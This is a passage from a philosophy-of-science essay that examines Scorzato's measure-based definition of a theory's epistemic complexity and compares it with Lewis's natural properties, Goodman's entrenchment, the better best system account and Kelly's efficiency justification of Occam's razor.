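Neither kind of equivalence guarantees the other. At speeds far below that of light, nobody can distinguish special relativity from Newtonian mechanics by measurement, but their laws are different. Conversely, Scorzato imagines replacing the standard unit of length with his own foot. Every law stays the same, and only what he labels as directly measurable changes. But if his foot is 25 centimetres long and swells and shrinks by 2.5 millimetres, every length becomes uncertain by 1 per cent, and a two-metre table can be measured only to within 2 centimetres. By his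 definition, this is a different and worse theory.

The kelvin and Celsius communities of the first section meet both conditions. The rule T = t + 273.15 translates all their statements, and it preserves precision, since a reading of 20 ± 1 °C becomes 293.15 ± 1 K. They therefore have one theory in two formulations. The thirteen symbols of the Celsius gas law do not make the theory more complex, because the same law can be written with four.

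The empirical condition also prevents a defender of Σ from leaving its definition to a translation manual. If nobody can measure Σ directly, the assumptions must include the definitions that link it to measurable quantities, which makes the formulation long again. The defender can keep it short only by claiming that Σ is directly measurable. Scorzato argues that this claim generally fails for realistic theories, because an ordinary reading breaks into separate pieces when translated into Σ or Ξ.

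This would also provide the rule missing from Feynman's claim that U = 0 is a trick. Under Scorzato's definition, the formulas for U₁, U₂ and all the others count towards the length unless someone can measure U without measuring anything else.

### The minimum

With these conditions in place, Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a theory as

C(T) = min length[P(L,B)]

Here P(L,B) is the list of assumptions written in the language L, with B as the basic measurable quantities. The minimum is taken over every pair of L and B that gives an equivalent formulation of T. The theory's conciseness is 1/C(T), so a theory whose shortest formulation has 500 symbols has a conciseness of 1/500.

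Suppose that two rival theories fit the data equally well, and that people know two ways of writing each:

| | First language | Second language | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 900 symbols | 600 symbols | 600 symbols |
| Theory B | 700 symbols | 1,100 symbols | 700 symbols |

Someone who fixes the first language in advance will prefer theory B, and someone who fixes the second will prefer theory A. The shortest known formulation of theory A has 600 symbols and that of theory B has 700, so theory A is simpler on this view. Supporters of theory B cannot blame the notation, because they were free to use the language that suits their theory best. They can change this result only by finding an equivalent formulation of theory B with fewer than 600 symbols.

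The result still depends on what people can measure. Scorzato regards this as part of the problem and not as an arbitrary choice. He has a good case, because people can invent a new word at will but not a more precise clock. However, a theory's complexity could then change when a new instrument makes a quantity measurable for the first time, because a formulation that treats this quantity as basic might become admissible. The definition also counts every symbol equally, and a different weighting might change the ranking.

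### Maxwell's equations

Scorzato uses classical electromagnetism to illustrate what the definition counts. In convenient units, Maxwell's equations are:

- ∇·**E** = ρ
- ∇·**B** = 0
- ∇×**E** = −∂**B**/∂t
- ∇×**B** = **j** + ∂**E**/∂t

**E** is the electric field, and **B**, in bold, is the magnetic field, not the set of basic measurable quantities. ρ is the electric charge density, and **j** is the electric current density. The equations describe how charges and currents produce the two fields and how a change in either field produces the other.

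These four lines are an incomplete theory because they do not specify which of their symbols stand for something measurable. Scorzato lists as measurable the positions of the charges, the times, the strengths of the two fields, the charge density and the current. An electric field meter measures **E** within some range, and a magnetometer measures **B**. The theory need not explain how these instruments work, but it has to assume that they exist and that the numbers on their displays correspond to the fields. One can take either the fields or the displayed numbers as basic. Using the numbers requires an extra assumption about how they relate to the fields, but observers then only have to agree on digits.

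Physicists can write the laws more briefly by using the potential A, a quantity with four components from which one can calculate both fields:

- □A = j
- ∂·A = 0

The box stands for the same combination of second derivatives as in □Ψ = −m²Ψ, and j without bold combines the charge density and the current. These two equations have nine symbols between them, while the four field equations have 31. But nobody can measure A, because many different potentials give exactly the same fields and no instrument can tell them apart. The formulation therefore has to define the quantities that people can measure:

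- **E** = −∇A⁰ − ∂**A**/∂t
- **B** = ∇×**A**
- j = (ρ, **j**)

In these definitions, A⁰ is one component of the potential and **A** stands for the other three. One can now compare the two formulations, leaving aside the definitions of operators such as ∇ and □:

| | With the fields | With the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 31 symbols | 9 symbols |
| Definitions of measurable quantities | none | 24 symbols |
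| Total | 31 symbols | 33 symbols |

A difference of two symbols is insignificant, since a slightly different way of counting would remove it, but the potential no longer has a large advantage. The tensor F from the first section loses some of its advantage in the same way, because a formulation that uses F must state which field component each matrix entry represents.

Scorzato does not consider the potential form notably more concise either. He thinks its real advantage is that it applies directly to observers moving at different constant speeds, so it covers more experiments with no appreciable loss of simplicity. However, formulations that cover different experiments are not empirically equivalent, so if he is right about this advantage, he is comparing two theories rather than two formulations of one theory.

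### How the definition changed

In a 2013 paper, Scorzato at first gave each formulation its own length instead of taking a minimum over languages. This was the length of the shortest known string that stated the theory's assumptions in the given language, including the definitions of the basic measurable quantities. One theory could therefore have a different complexity in each language. He wanted to show that the trivialisation argument fails for almost any notion of complexity once a theory has to stay connected to measurements, and he said at the time that he was not proposing a new notion.

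In 2016 Scorzato assigned a single number to each theory by taking the minimum over all "available" languages. An appendix to his *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) extends the minimum to all possible formulations "in any language", but also describes it as a minimum over the available ones. The 2025 paper keeps "in any language" and no longer lists the language among the parts of a theory.

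Scorzato also changed the condition on direct measurements. Until 2016, he required the reported range to be connected, meaning all in one piece. In 2025, he calls the range an error-box and requires it to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a single quantity the two conditions are the same, because a connected range on a line is an interval, and every interval is convex. They differ when an instrument measures two or more quantities together. For example, an L-shaped region is connected but not convex, because the straight line between its two ends passes outside it.

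He made the change because of cases like grue. Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour and the time it was first seen, which is close to Goodman's date t. Both measurements are uncertain, so the result is a small rectangle on a chart of colour against time. Translating it into grue and bleen moves the parts before and after t to different places, splitting the rectangle into two diagonally opposite blocks. If the instrument is precise, the blocks are separate, so the old condition would exclude them. The blocks from a crude instrument can overlap, and the result is then connected but still not convex.

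### Languages that nobody has thought of

The word "available" is open to an objection. If the minimum covers only the languages that people have thought of, a theory's complexity depends on how inventive they have been. It could drop when someone invents a new language, even though the theory itself has not changed.

Scorzato accepts the dependence but denies that it introduces a bias. Shorter formulations are hard to find, and in his view the measure should reflect the limits of our knowledge. If someone feels that a theory is simpler than its rival but cannot write it more briefly in any language, it is unclear what they mean by "simpler". If they find a shorter formulation, they have made a discovery about the theory. Supporters of theory B in the example above would deserve to win if they found an equivalent formulation of 500 symbols.

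This is a good reply if C is an estimate, but less convincing if C is supposed to be a property of the theory. When physicists measure the electron's mass more precisely, they revise their estimate and do not say that the mass has changed. The later wording, "in any language", allows the same distinction. A theory has one minimum length for a given set of measurable quantities, and people who find shorter formulations get closer to it.

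But the later wording also commits Scorzato to a stronger claim. If only available languages count, the measure is non-trivial as long as nobody has found a very short formulation that preserves the measurements. If all languages count, it is non-trivial only if no such formulation exists, even in a language nobody has imagined. In 2013 Scorzato conceded that he could not exclude the existence of a measurable Σ, though he considered it implausible. This doesn't affect the version limited to available languages, but it leaves the later version's non-triviality unproven, since a single undiscovered formulation would make a theory's complexity trivial.

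### Estimating the length

Nobody can calculate C exactly for a real theory. Any known formulation gives an upper limit, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter one exists. This has been proved for Kolmogorov complexity. Scorzato suspects that it also holds for his measure, but the proof assumes one fixed language, so it does not carry over easily.

The practical obstacles are just as serious. Modern theories combine assumptions from many fields, so finding the shortest formulation of one theory could mean rewriting a substantial part of science. Sometimes nobody has a full list of the assumptions, because the theory is still preliminary or because people overlook an assumption until someone proposes a rival theory without it.

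Scientists rarely need the total, however, because they usually compare theories that share most of their assumptions, and only the difference matters. Scorzato gives the example of special relativity and the older Galilean relativity, which in their most concise modern forms differ by one postulate about inertial frames (the viewpoints of observers moving at constant velocity). The Galilean postulate is "time and space intervals are constant in all inertial frames", and the special relativity postulate is "the speed of light is constant in all inertial frames". Each has ten words. A more suitable language could shorten both, but each would still need symbols for concepts such as time, space and velocity. Scorzato concludes that only a radical reformulation, unknown at present, could make the Galilean theory the more concise of the two. The Galilean theory also makes wrong predictions at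 high speeds, and correcting them with ad hoc assumptions would make it clearly longer.

Comparing the shortest known formulations of two theories can rank them in the wrong order. If those formulations have 1,000 and 1,200 symbols, the shortest possible ones could still have 900 and 300. Such an error is less likely when the theories have much in common, because a language that shortens the common part will shorten both.

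Scorzato bases his estimate on the ordinary language of science. He doubts that a complete rewriting would save very much, because scientists have already put much effort into simplifying this language, and the need to preserve measurements makes it hard to find a radically different one that works. He puts the specific assumptions of a typical theory at roughly 10 to 1,000 characters. Including about ten theories from background science brings the total to roughly 100 to 10,000 characters.

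Scorzato often does not count at all. In *The oxidative phosophorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, a study of a dispute in biochemistry, he gives assumptions T-shirt sizes such as S and M. He argues that a full formal version would take a great deal of work and that the next experiment would probably force people to rewrite it, so scientists usually do better to spend the time on the experiment.

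A critic could answer that the ordinary language of science is not neutral. Scientists developed it while working with the theories they already accepted, so it has short terms for what those theories need. A new theory may look long only because nobody has yet invented abbreviations for it. Its supporters can introduce some, as long as they preserve the measurements, but this takes time, and until then the estimate will favour the established theory.

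In practice, Scorzato writes both theories in the language that scientists already use, which is similar to fixing one language in advance. But if someone presents a shorter equivalent formulation in an unfamiliar language, he has to accept it, while a supporter of a fixed reference machine can ignore it.

Scorzato does not regard the imprecision as a defect. When theories have roughly the same amount of assumptions, scientists do not use simplicity to choose between them, because they know that an overlooked formulation could reverse the order. They suspend judgement and look for experiments for which the theories predict different results. In other cases the difference is far larger than any plausible error, for example when one theory is a patchwork of separate models or a plain collection of experimental reports. He compares complexity to other scientific quantities, which people can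 define precisely but only estimate. On his account, this explains why scientists can disagree about simplicity for years and still eventually agree.

### Choosing between theories

Scorzato combines conciseness and empirical accuracy in a single rule. One theory is better than another if it is no worse in either respect and better in at least one, by more than the uncertainty of the estimates. The theories that no other theory beats form the state of the art, and the rest are ruled out.

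Suppose that people can estimate lengths to within about 100 symbols, and that four theories cover the same phenomena:

| | Length | Typical error of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Theory W | 500 symbols | 1 per cent |
| Theory X | 900 symbols | 1 per cent |
| Theory Y | 2,000 symbols | 0.1 per cent |
| Theory Z | 550 symbols | 1 per cent |

W rules out X because it is much shorter and equally accurate. W and Z are too close for the rule to favor either. Y also remains because it is more accurate, though longer. The rule does not fix how many extra symbols a given gain in accuracy justifies, and Scorzato considers any such ratio arbitrary. People who need a prediction can choose among W, Y and Z according to the precision they require, or take a weighted average.

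Accuracy has one dimension for each quantity that people have measured. A theory counts as no less accurate than its rival only if it does at least as well on every dimension. This also accounts for a theory's scope, since one can treat a theory as very inaccurate about anything it does not cover.

Rival theories often fail on different experiments, so that neither is at least as accurate as the other on every measurement. Scorzato repairs both before comparing them. Suppose the first theory explains only experiment 1 and the second explains only experiment 2. The first then gets the ad hoc assumption that experiment 2 was unreliable, and the second gets the assumption that experiment 1 was. Both theories now fit all the results, and their full lengths can be compared. A single repair rarely settles which theory is shorter, but if the same theory needs more repairs after further experiments,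 it eventually becomes undoubtedly longer than its rival. Scorzato thinks this is what scientists usually mean when they say that an experiment has ruled out a theory, even though one more ad hoc assumption could always save it.

The rule also handles the case of the professor's students in the first section. It excludes even the version that predicted the result correctly if a shorter theory fits the same data equally well.

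The collection of all experimental reports is harder to remove from the state of the art, because only a theory that matches it everywhere can beat it. A good law with a short list of exceptions may do this, and it would be far shorter. But when experiments produce surprising results in which nobody can find a pattern, there may be no such law, and Scorzato accepts that the collection may then be the best theory available. A very short theory with almost no empirical content can also remain in the state of the art, because no other theory is shorter. Scorzato sees no unambiguous way to exclude such theories and thinks one probably should not try. On his definition, science makes progress when a theory drops out of the state of the art, so adding unsurprising reports to the collection is not progress by itself.

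These verdicts are provisional, since a new experiment or a better estimate of length can bring a discarded theory back. Unlike Solomonoff, Scorzato does not claim that the shorter of two theories is more likely to be true or to succeed in future. He takes the preference for conciseness as a working assumption and proposes to test it like a scientific hypothesis, by checking whether it reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree.

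## Views that restrict the vocabulary, accept relativity or abandon length

Scorzato compares formulations in every language and relies on measurement to exclude Ξ. Other philosophers would restrict the vocabulary, or accept that a theory's simplicity varies with the vocabulary used. Kevin Kelly considers the question scientists are trying to answer instead of measuring statements.

### Lewis's natural properties

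David Lewis came to the problem by asking what makes something a law of nature. Even if every coin in somebody's pocket is silver, nobody would call that regularity a law. Following John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, Lewis compared all the true systems of statements about the world by their strength and simplicity. A system is strong if it is informative, and simple if its axioms are simple. "Everything is identical to itself" is very simple but gives no information, whereas a complete list of the value of every field at every point is very informative but not simple at all. The best system strikes the best balance between the two, and the laws are the regularities among its axioms and their consequences.

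Lewis saw that this competition breaks down if a system may use any vocabulary:

1. Take any system S, however complicated.
2. Introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where S holds, and to nothing in any other world.
3. "Everything is F" is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true, so this one axiom has the same content as S.
4. The same trick works for every system, so a stronger system need not be any less simple. The best system may as well include every truth.
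5. Every true regularity follows from that system, so it becomes a law that the coins in the pocket are silver.

F expresses a whole theory in one predicate, just as Ξ expresses one in a single quantity. One possible response is to require that a system's consequences be derivable by fixed rules, on the grounds that nobody can derive anything from "everything is F". Lewis thought this requirement could not solve the problem by itself. He instead required the basic terms of the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties, which are those that make things really resemble one another. The usual examples are mass and charge. Green is much less natural, and grue less natural still. Lewis held that the world determines which properties are natural, whatever language people speak. He admitted that it was still difficult to say what makes one formulation simpler than another, but he no longer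 thought it impossible.

Lewis's best argument is that we need natural properties for other purposes. Physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike. This would have been trivial if every collection of things counted equally as sharing a property, because any two neutrinos belong to different collections. Physicists had found that a natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others. Lewis also used natural properties to explain causation, exact duplication and what words refer to, so he did not invent them to get rid of F.

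Naturalness also comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter and less complex. He therefore still measures length in a fixed language, but he thinks the world determines which language that is.

Lewis's verdicts can differ from Scorzato's. When physicists write the laws of electromagnetism with the potential, Scorzato also counts the definitions of measurable quantities, which Lewis's rule does not require. If the potential were a perfectly natural property, Lewis would count only the nine symbols of the laws, even though no instrument can detect the potential.

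### How anyone could know which properties are natural

Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists could never check whether they had the right vocabulary. Physicists could complete a theory that is true, strong and very simple in their own terms, but if those terms do not refer to perfectly natural properties, its axioms may not be laws. No experiment could reveal this, because a translation into the right terms would make the same predictions. According to Wolfgang Schwarz, scientists in practice assume that the world follows regularities that are simple to state in our language, including our mathematics. Lewis's restriction supports that practice only if our basic terms are at least roughly the natural ones.

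Lewis had already argued in 1983 that physicists discover laws and natural properties together. They posited quark colours, a kind of charge unrelated to visible colour, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without them. If laws become simple when stated in some vocabulary, that is evidence that its terms are natural.

That is a fair description of physics, but the same test seems to favour Ξ, since no law is much simpler than Ξ = 0. Lewis therefore needs another way to exclude such terms. Perfectly natural properties are intrinsic, meaning that whether a thing has one depends only on the thing itself. He can exclude F on this ground, because whether a proton is F depends on everything else in its world.

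Feynman's U, the sum of the squared mismatches with every law, is harder to exclude in this way, because we calculate it from the fields and matter in each place. But Lewis also held that the perfectly natural properties describe everything completely and without redundancy. U is zero everywhere in our world, so it cannot by itself describe how an electron differs from a proton. If we add the ordinary quantities that do, U becomes redundant, because we can calculate it from them.

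I think this is a good answer to Ξ for anyone who accepts natural properties, but it does not always determine a unique vocabulary. For example, any two of mass, volume and density are enough to define the third, so a vocabulary without redundancy could include any two of them.

Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, think that F is less dangerous than Lewis feared and can be dealt with without appealing to natural properties.

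### Quine, Goodman and Gärdenfors

Three other philosophers based their restrictions on the vocabulary on facts about the people who use it. W. V. Quine argued in the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) that humans are born with a sense of similarity, which makes two green emeralds seem more alike than a green one and a blue one. Without it, no child could learn a word from a few examples. Quine thought that natural selection explains why this sense is fairly reliable, since creatures that group things badly make bad predictions and tend to die young. Scientists then correct it, as when zoologists class the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, although it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

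In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) doubts that evolution can justify a preference for simplicity. Selection may have made our ancestors good at finding food, but it is unclear how it could have prepared them for scientific questions that nobody had yet encountered. We would need Occam's razor to assume that their habits extend to such questions. Quine could answer that scientists improve on their inborn sense of similarity, but they judge these improvements by the success of the resulting theories, and simplicity is part of that success.

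Goodman's own solution to the grue problem was entrenchment, a predicate's record of past use in predictions. People have used "green" in countless predictions and "grue" in almost none. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman rejects the one with the less entrenched predicate. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to, not to the word itself, so the French "vert" is as entrenched as "green". Dorst (2014) remarks in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this solution.

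The obvious objection is that if people had always made predictions with "grue", they should, by the same rule, expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted this. He wanted to describe how the predictions we accept differ from those we reject, and he thought predicates become the right ones by becoming entrenched. His rule therefore describes a practice but gives no reason to think another community's practice would be worse.

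Peter Gärdenfors uses geometry instead of language to define natural properties. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness, weight and time. A natural property is a convex region of this space, so anything that lies between two things with the property also has it. Grue is not convex. A green emerald first seen ten years before Goodman's date is grue, and so is a blue one first seen two years after it. The point halfway between them is a blue-green emerald first seen four years before the date, which is not grue.

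The result depends on the dimensions. If one of them measured grueness instead of hue, grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors can reply that the dimensions of perception don't depend on which words people choose, since experiments on how people judge similarity can reveal them. This reply is stronger for colour than for physics, where the dimensions come from scientific theories. Scorzato's solution to the grue problem builds on Gärdenfors's work but ties convexity to measurement.

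### New concepts and long lists of exceptions

A restriction on vocabulary must not exclude good new concepts. When Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed quarks in 1964, the concept had no record of successful predictions, and people have no innate sense of which particles contain the same quarks. A rule that required either one would have excluded the concept.

Lewis has no difficulty here, because a property can be natural before anyone has thought of it. Quine can say that physicists revised their standards of similarity. Goodman's rule rejects a new predicate only if it conflicts with a better entrenched one that fits the evidence equally well. A new predicate can also inherit some entrenchment from a more general one, as "carries a fraction of the electron's charge" could from "carries an electric charge". Gärdenfors has to let physicists add new dimensions to the space, but convexity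 does not determine which ones. A theory that brings its own dimensions would partly set the standard by which he judges it.

Theories with long lists of exceptions raise the opposite problem, because restrictions on vocabulary can fail to exclude them. An example is the claim that all emeralds are green except for 1,000 blue stones, each identified by its place and date of discovery. Every term in it is familiar. Each exception also covers a small convex region, so the individual properties pass Gärdenfors's test. If those 1,000 stones did look blue, "all emeralds are green" no longer fits the evidence, so it gives no grounds under Goodman's rule for rejecting the version with exceptions.

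Restricting the vocabulary cannot replace a measure of length, but it makes that measure useful. If nobody may introduce a single word to cover all of a theory's exceptions, each exception makes the theory longer. Lewis needs both the restriction and the measure, since his best system must be simple as well as natural. He also requires it to be entirely true, which seems to exclude laws with exceptions. Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, argues that a best system can still contain such laws. He draws on David Braddon-Mitchell's idea that a system may give up a little truth for a large gain in simplicity, much as a compressed photograph loses some detail to save space.

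### A ranking for each science

Lewis's restriction also creates a problem for sciences other than physics. "Predator" and "interest rate" do not refer to perfectly natural properties, so a regularity in ecology or economics is a law only if it follows from axioms about properties such as mass and charge. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender therefore dropped the privileged vocabulary in 2009 and called the result the "better best system" account. According to Backmann and Reutlinger's summary in *Better Best Systems*, a true generalisation is a law of a science if it belongs to the best system stated in that science's predicates.

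If ecological laws hold, it can look as though the particles in foxes and rabbits conspire to make the populations follow them. In *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, Callender and Cohen (2010) argue that their revised account explains how ecology can have laws without such a conspiracy.

Comparing theories only within a given vocabulary also limits the problem F causes. "Everything is F" comes out best in any vocabulary that contains F, but it does not affect comparisons in vocabularies without F. Nobody has to show that F is unnatural, and van Fraassen's worry about finding the one right vocabulary no longer arises.

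Critics worry that advocates of any doctrine could now choose the vocabulary in which it does best. Astrologers, for example, could rank systems using a vocabulary of star signs and temperaments. Cohen and Callender have a partial answer, because every competing system must still be true. The choice of vocabulary affects how easily a truth can be stated, but if people born under Aries are no more reckless than others, it cannot make it a law that they are.

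This answer is weaker against a theory that already fits the evidence. Supporters of the emerald theory with 1,000 exceptions could introduce one word for "green, or blue if on the list". Their theory would then be a single short sentence, and the best system in their vocabulary might well include it. If Cohen and Callender replied that no actual science uses that word, they would need a reason to count mineralogy as a science but not the exception-list theory, and they could not get that reason from the ranking of systems.

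A related difficulty arises when rival theories use different vocabularies. In the example from the previous section, theory B is shorter in the first language and theory A is shorter in the second. On the better best system account, both rankings are correct, each in its own language. Scorzato would compare the theories' shortest formulations and prefer A. Scientists who must choose between A and B need some way to compare them across languages, which relativity to a language does not provide. They could combine the two vocabularies into a common language, but either side could first add a word that shortens its own theory.

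Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Sonsayar (2021), in *Is Relativized BSA Anti-Realist?*, argues that the relativised account is anti-realist about laws, which its supporters deny. Backmann and Reutlinger consider the account incomplete at best, because it does not account for some typical features of laws outside physics. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026), in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, list it among many current variants of Lewis's theory, some of which add other virtues to simplicity and strength.

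### Kuhn and Sober on local standards

Thomas Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists choose theories by shared values such as accuracy, scope and simplicity, but that they have no formula for applying these values or weighing them against each other. His example was the choice between Copernicus's astronomy, with the Sun at the centre, and Ptolemy's, with the Earth at the centre. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it explained the rough pattern of the planets' movements with one circle per planet, while Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system.

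Kuhn also noticed that values change after a new theory succeeds, because scientists partly learn what to value from the theories that have worked. This helps explain why communities disagree, but it also means the established theory has influenced the standard scientists use to judge its rivals.

Elliott Sober argues that there is no general justification for preferring simple theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on simplicity, he thinks each appeal to parsimony depends on background assumptions about its subject. Biologists who reconstruct family trees of species, for instance, often prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. If a trait has a 1 per cent chance of changing on any branch, a history with one change is 99 times as probable as an otherwise identical history with two. If the chance is 50 per cent, the two histories are equally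 probable, so the number of changes gives no reason to prefer either.

On Sober's view, supporters of a doctrine cannot choose their own standard for judging it, because biologists can investigate how often traits change. A community that counted changes in some eccentric way would have to defend the assumption that those changes are rare. The drawback is that Occam's razor then has no authority of its own, and in this example the reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis comes entirely from the biological facts.

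Peter Ludlow went further and held that simplicity is "in the eye of the theorist", by which he meant a whole scientific community. His main example was a dispute in linguistics, where Paul Postal had argued in 1972 that his theory of grammar was better because it did without a level of representation called deep structure and used only one kind of rule. Ludlow answered that there is no neutral way to decide what counts as a piece of theoretical machinery, how to count the pieces or how to weigh them. For any measure that favours one theory, somebody can devise another that favours its rival. He concluded that a simple theory is just one that its users find easy to work with.

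Barrios, in *Simple Is Not Easy*, objects that linguists have often simplified theories to explain more, even when this made the theories harder to use. The equation □Ψ = −m²Ψ also counts against Ludlow's conclusion that simplicity is ease of use, since physicists consider the equation simple although it takes years of training to use. But these objections do not answer Ludlow's point about measures, because rejecting his conclusion does not provide a neutral way of counting.

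### Kelly's shortest route to the truth

Kelly avoids counting symbols. In an earlier paper, Kelly (2004) argues that simplicity helps by keeping scientists from changing their minds more often than necessary. Philosophers usually expect it to point at the true theory, as a compass needle points at a destination. Kelly compares it instead to good directions, which may begin by sending a traveller the opposite way to reach a motorway.

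His basic model concerns what he calls effects. A real effect eventually shows up, though perhaps very late, and an unreal one never does. Scientists want to know which effects will ever occur, and only finitely many will. After each laboratory report, they may name a set of effects or decline to answer. The simplest answer is the set of effects seen so far.

For example, scientists may want to know whether a law y = f(x) is a constant, a straight line or a parabola. Each measurement gives a small range of values, so any finite number of measurements that fit a constant also fit a line with a very slight tilt. If the true law is tilted, sufficiently precise measurements will eventually exclude the constant. The tilt is an effect, and a slight curve in the line would be another.

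One scientist always gives the simplest answer. Another starts with "straight line" before there is any sign of a tilt. If no tilt appears, the second scientist must at some point switch to "constant", or they would never find the truth if the law is constant. But the tilt may appear just after the switch. In the worst case, the numbers of changes of mind are:

| True law | Starts with the simplest answer | Starts with "straight line" |
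|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| Straight line | 1 | 2 |
| Parabola | 2 | 3 |

Kelly's theorem generalises this. He judges a method by how many false answers it gives, how often it changes its answer, and how late those changes come. Among methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, the efficient ones are exactly those that never give any answer but the simplest and never abandon it while it remains the simplest. Any method that breaks these rules has an alternative that does better on these measures in the worst case, at every level of complexity.

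The theorem makes substantial assumptions, though not that the world is probably simple. The number of effects must be finite, because otherwise no method could be sure of finding the truth. The laboratory must never report an effect that isn't there. Each stage must have a single simplest answer, although Kelly has a weaker result for ties. The original proof covers only methods that do not choose at random, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson later extended it to a wide class of methods that do.

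Kelly's result depends on comparing worst cases, and he admits that it does not hold for averages unless simple worlds are probable enough. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that no effect exists, a 60 per cent chance that one appears early, and a 10 per cent chance that one appears late. Someone who predicts an effect, but gives up that prediction if none appears early, never changes their mind if the effect appears early, changes it once if there is no effect, and changes it twice if the effect appears late. The average is 0.5 changes. Someone who follows Occam's razor changes their mind once whenever an effect appears, for an average of 0.7 changes.

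Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that efficiency in the long run gives no reason to trust a theory's predictions now. Passengers board an aircraft because they expect ordinary aerodynamics to hold tomorrow. A grue-like rival fits all past flights as well but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly's theorem favours the ordinary theory because it may avoid a change of mind, but the passengers are worried about whether the aircraft will stay in the air. Fitzpatrick considers the reply that nobody has solved Hume's problem of induction, so efficiency may be the most we can get. He answers that prediction is too central to science for a justification of Occam's razor to leave it out.

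The online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) supports Kelly's approach. Its writer, a friend of Kelly's, finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling but expects that this can be fixed.

The approach has had some success with real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes Oliver Schulte's work on conservation laws, which explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. His method chooses laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible. On the available data, its predictions exactly match those of the Standard Model's conservation laws. By this method's measure of simplicity, a theory with more independent laws is simpler because it rules out more reactions. Counting symbols would probably give the opposite ranking.

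### How language returns in the question

Kelly's measure does not change when people recode their observations, even with words like "grue". It depends only on which observations are possible and which answers they would rule out. In the emerald example, suppose the possible answers are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for one of many dates. Someone who predicts green changes their mind at most once, when a blue emerald appears. Someone who predicts grue for a particular date may have to switch to green when that date passes, and then switch again when a blue emerald appears. Speakers of the grue language would count the same changes of mind, so they would agree that predicting green is more efficient.

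But this result depends on the list of answers, which contains one green hypothesis and many grue ones. David Chart devised a version of the problem in which the same reasoning favours grue. A simple version of this kind uses one fixed date t for grue, and the possible answers are that all emeralds are grue, or that they are grue up to some date s and bleen from then on. "All emeralds are green" is on this list, as the case in which s is t. Someone who predicts grue changes their mind at most once. Someone who predicts green may have to switch when a blue emerald appears at t, and again if later emeralds turn out green.

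Schulte accepts Chart's result and takes it as proof that the approach has no bias towards green. He adds that whether the approach solves Goodman's problem depends on what one takes the problem to be. Both communities can use the method to work out what to infer from a given list of answers, but not to choose which list to start from.

The difficulty remains if we extend the list of possible answers to include every history in which newly observed emeralds change colour only finitely many times. Such a history also changes between grue and bleen only finitely many times, because the two descriptions differ by a single change at t. Recoding the colours therefore rearranges the histories on the list without adding or removing any, and it swaps "all green" with "all grue". Kelly's measure is unaffected by recoding, so it must rank these two hypotheses equally.

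Scientists can break the tie by asking a more specific question. If they ask how many times the colour changes, the answer is zero under the green hypothesis and one under the grue hypothesis. If they ask how many times emeralds change between grue and bleen, the answers are reversed. Everyone who uses Kelly's method gets the same advice about each question, but scientists still have to choose which question to ask.

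The same thing happens in curve fitting. If scientists assume that the law is a polynomial in x, the line y = x has one term and the cubic y = (x − 2)³ + 2 has four when multiplied out. If they instead assume that it is a polynomial in u, where u = (x − 2)³ + 2, the cubic becomes y = u, which has one term. The line is not a polynomial in u, so it is not a possible answer.

Kelly can reply that scientists ask about colours, causes or conservation laws for reasons unrelated to making one answer look simple. That is usually true, but those reasons come from interests and background knowledge, where Kuhn and Sober located the standards of simplicity. Kelly and Genin's later work, *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, starts from the information that observers could obtain about the world. This bases simplicity on observation, as Scorzato does, but green and grue remain equally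 simple if both communities can record the colour and the date of every emerald.

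## Whether measurement rules out trivially short formulations

Unlike Kelly, Scorzato finds a difference between green and grue even if people can record the colour and date of every emerald. Every measurement has some uncertainty, and translating a reading into grue can split its range of uncertainty into pieces. He uses the same idea against Σ and Ξ. If he is right, nobody can shrink a realistic theory to a symbol or two without losing precision or writing more symbols elsewhere.

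### One reading, one range

Scorzato (2025) postulates that a single direct measurement gives a central value with a convex error-box around it. One thermometer reading therefore cannot be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

Such results do occur, but they come from several readings or from a calculation. For example, someone who measures only the kinetic energy of a ball on a straight track may work out that it is moving at 2 metres per second, either left or right. The postulate allows this because the velocity is calculated rather than read directly.

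An error-box is shorthand for a probability distribution, so Scorzato also gives a version for distributions. For any level of probability, the values that reach that level must form a convex set. For a single quantity, this means that the distribution has one peak. This requirement applies to the distribution that a theory predicts for one reading, whereas a chart of many readings may have several peaks. For example, each electron that passes through two slits leaves only one dot on a photographic plate, and bands appear only after many dots, so the bands are not a counterexample.

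The postulate is only a necessary condition, so quantities that nobody can measure might still satisfy it. If an important theory looked simpler in terms of such quantities, Scorzato would have to refine the postulate.

### Packing several quantities into one number

A supporter of Ξ could secretly measure ordinary quantities and translate the results. Scorzato replies that they could not, in general, report each translated result as one value with one unbroken range.

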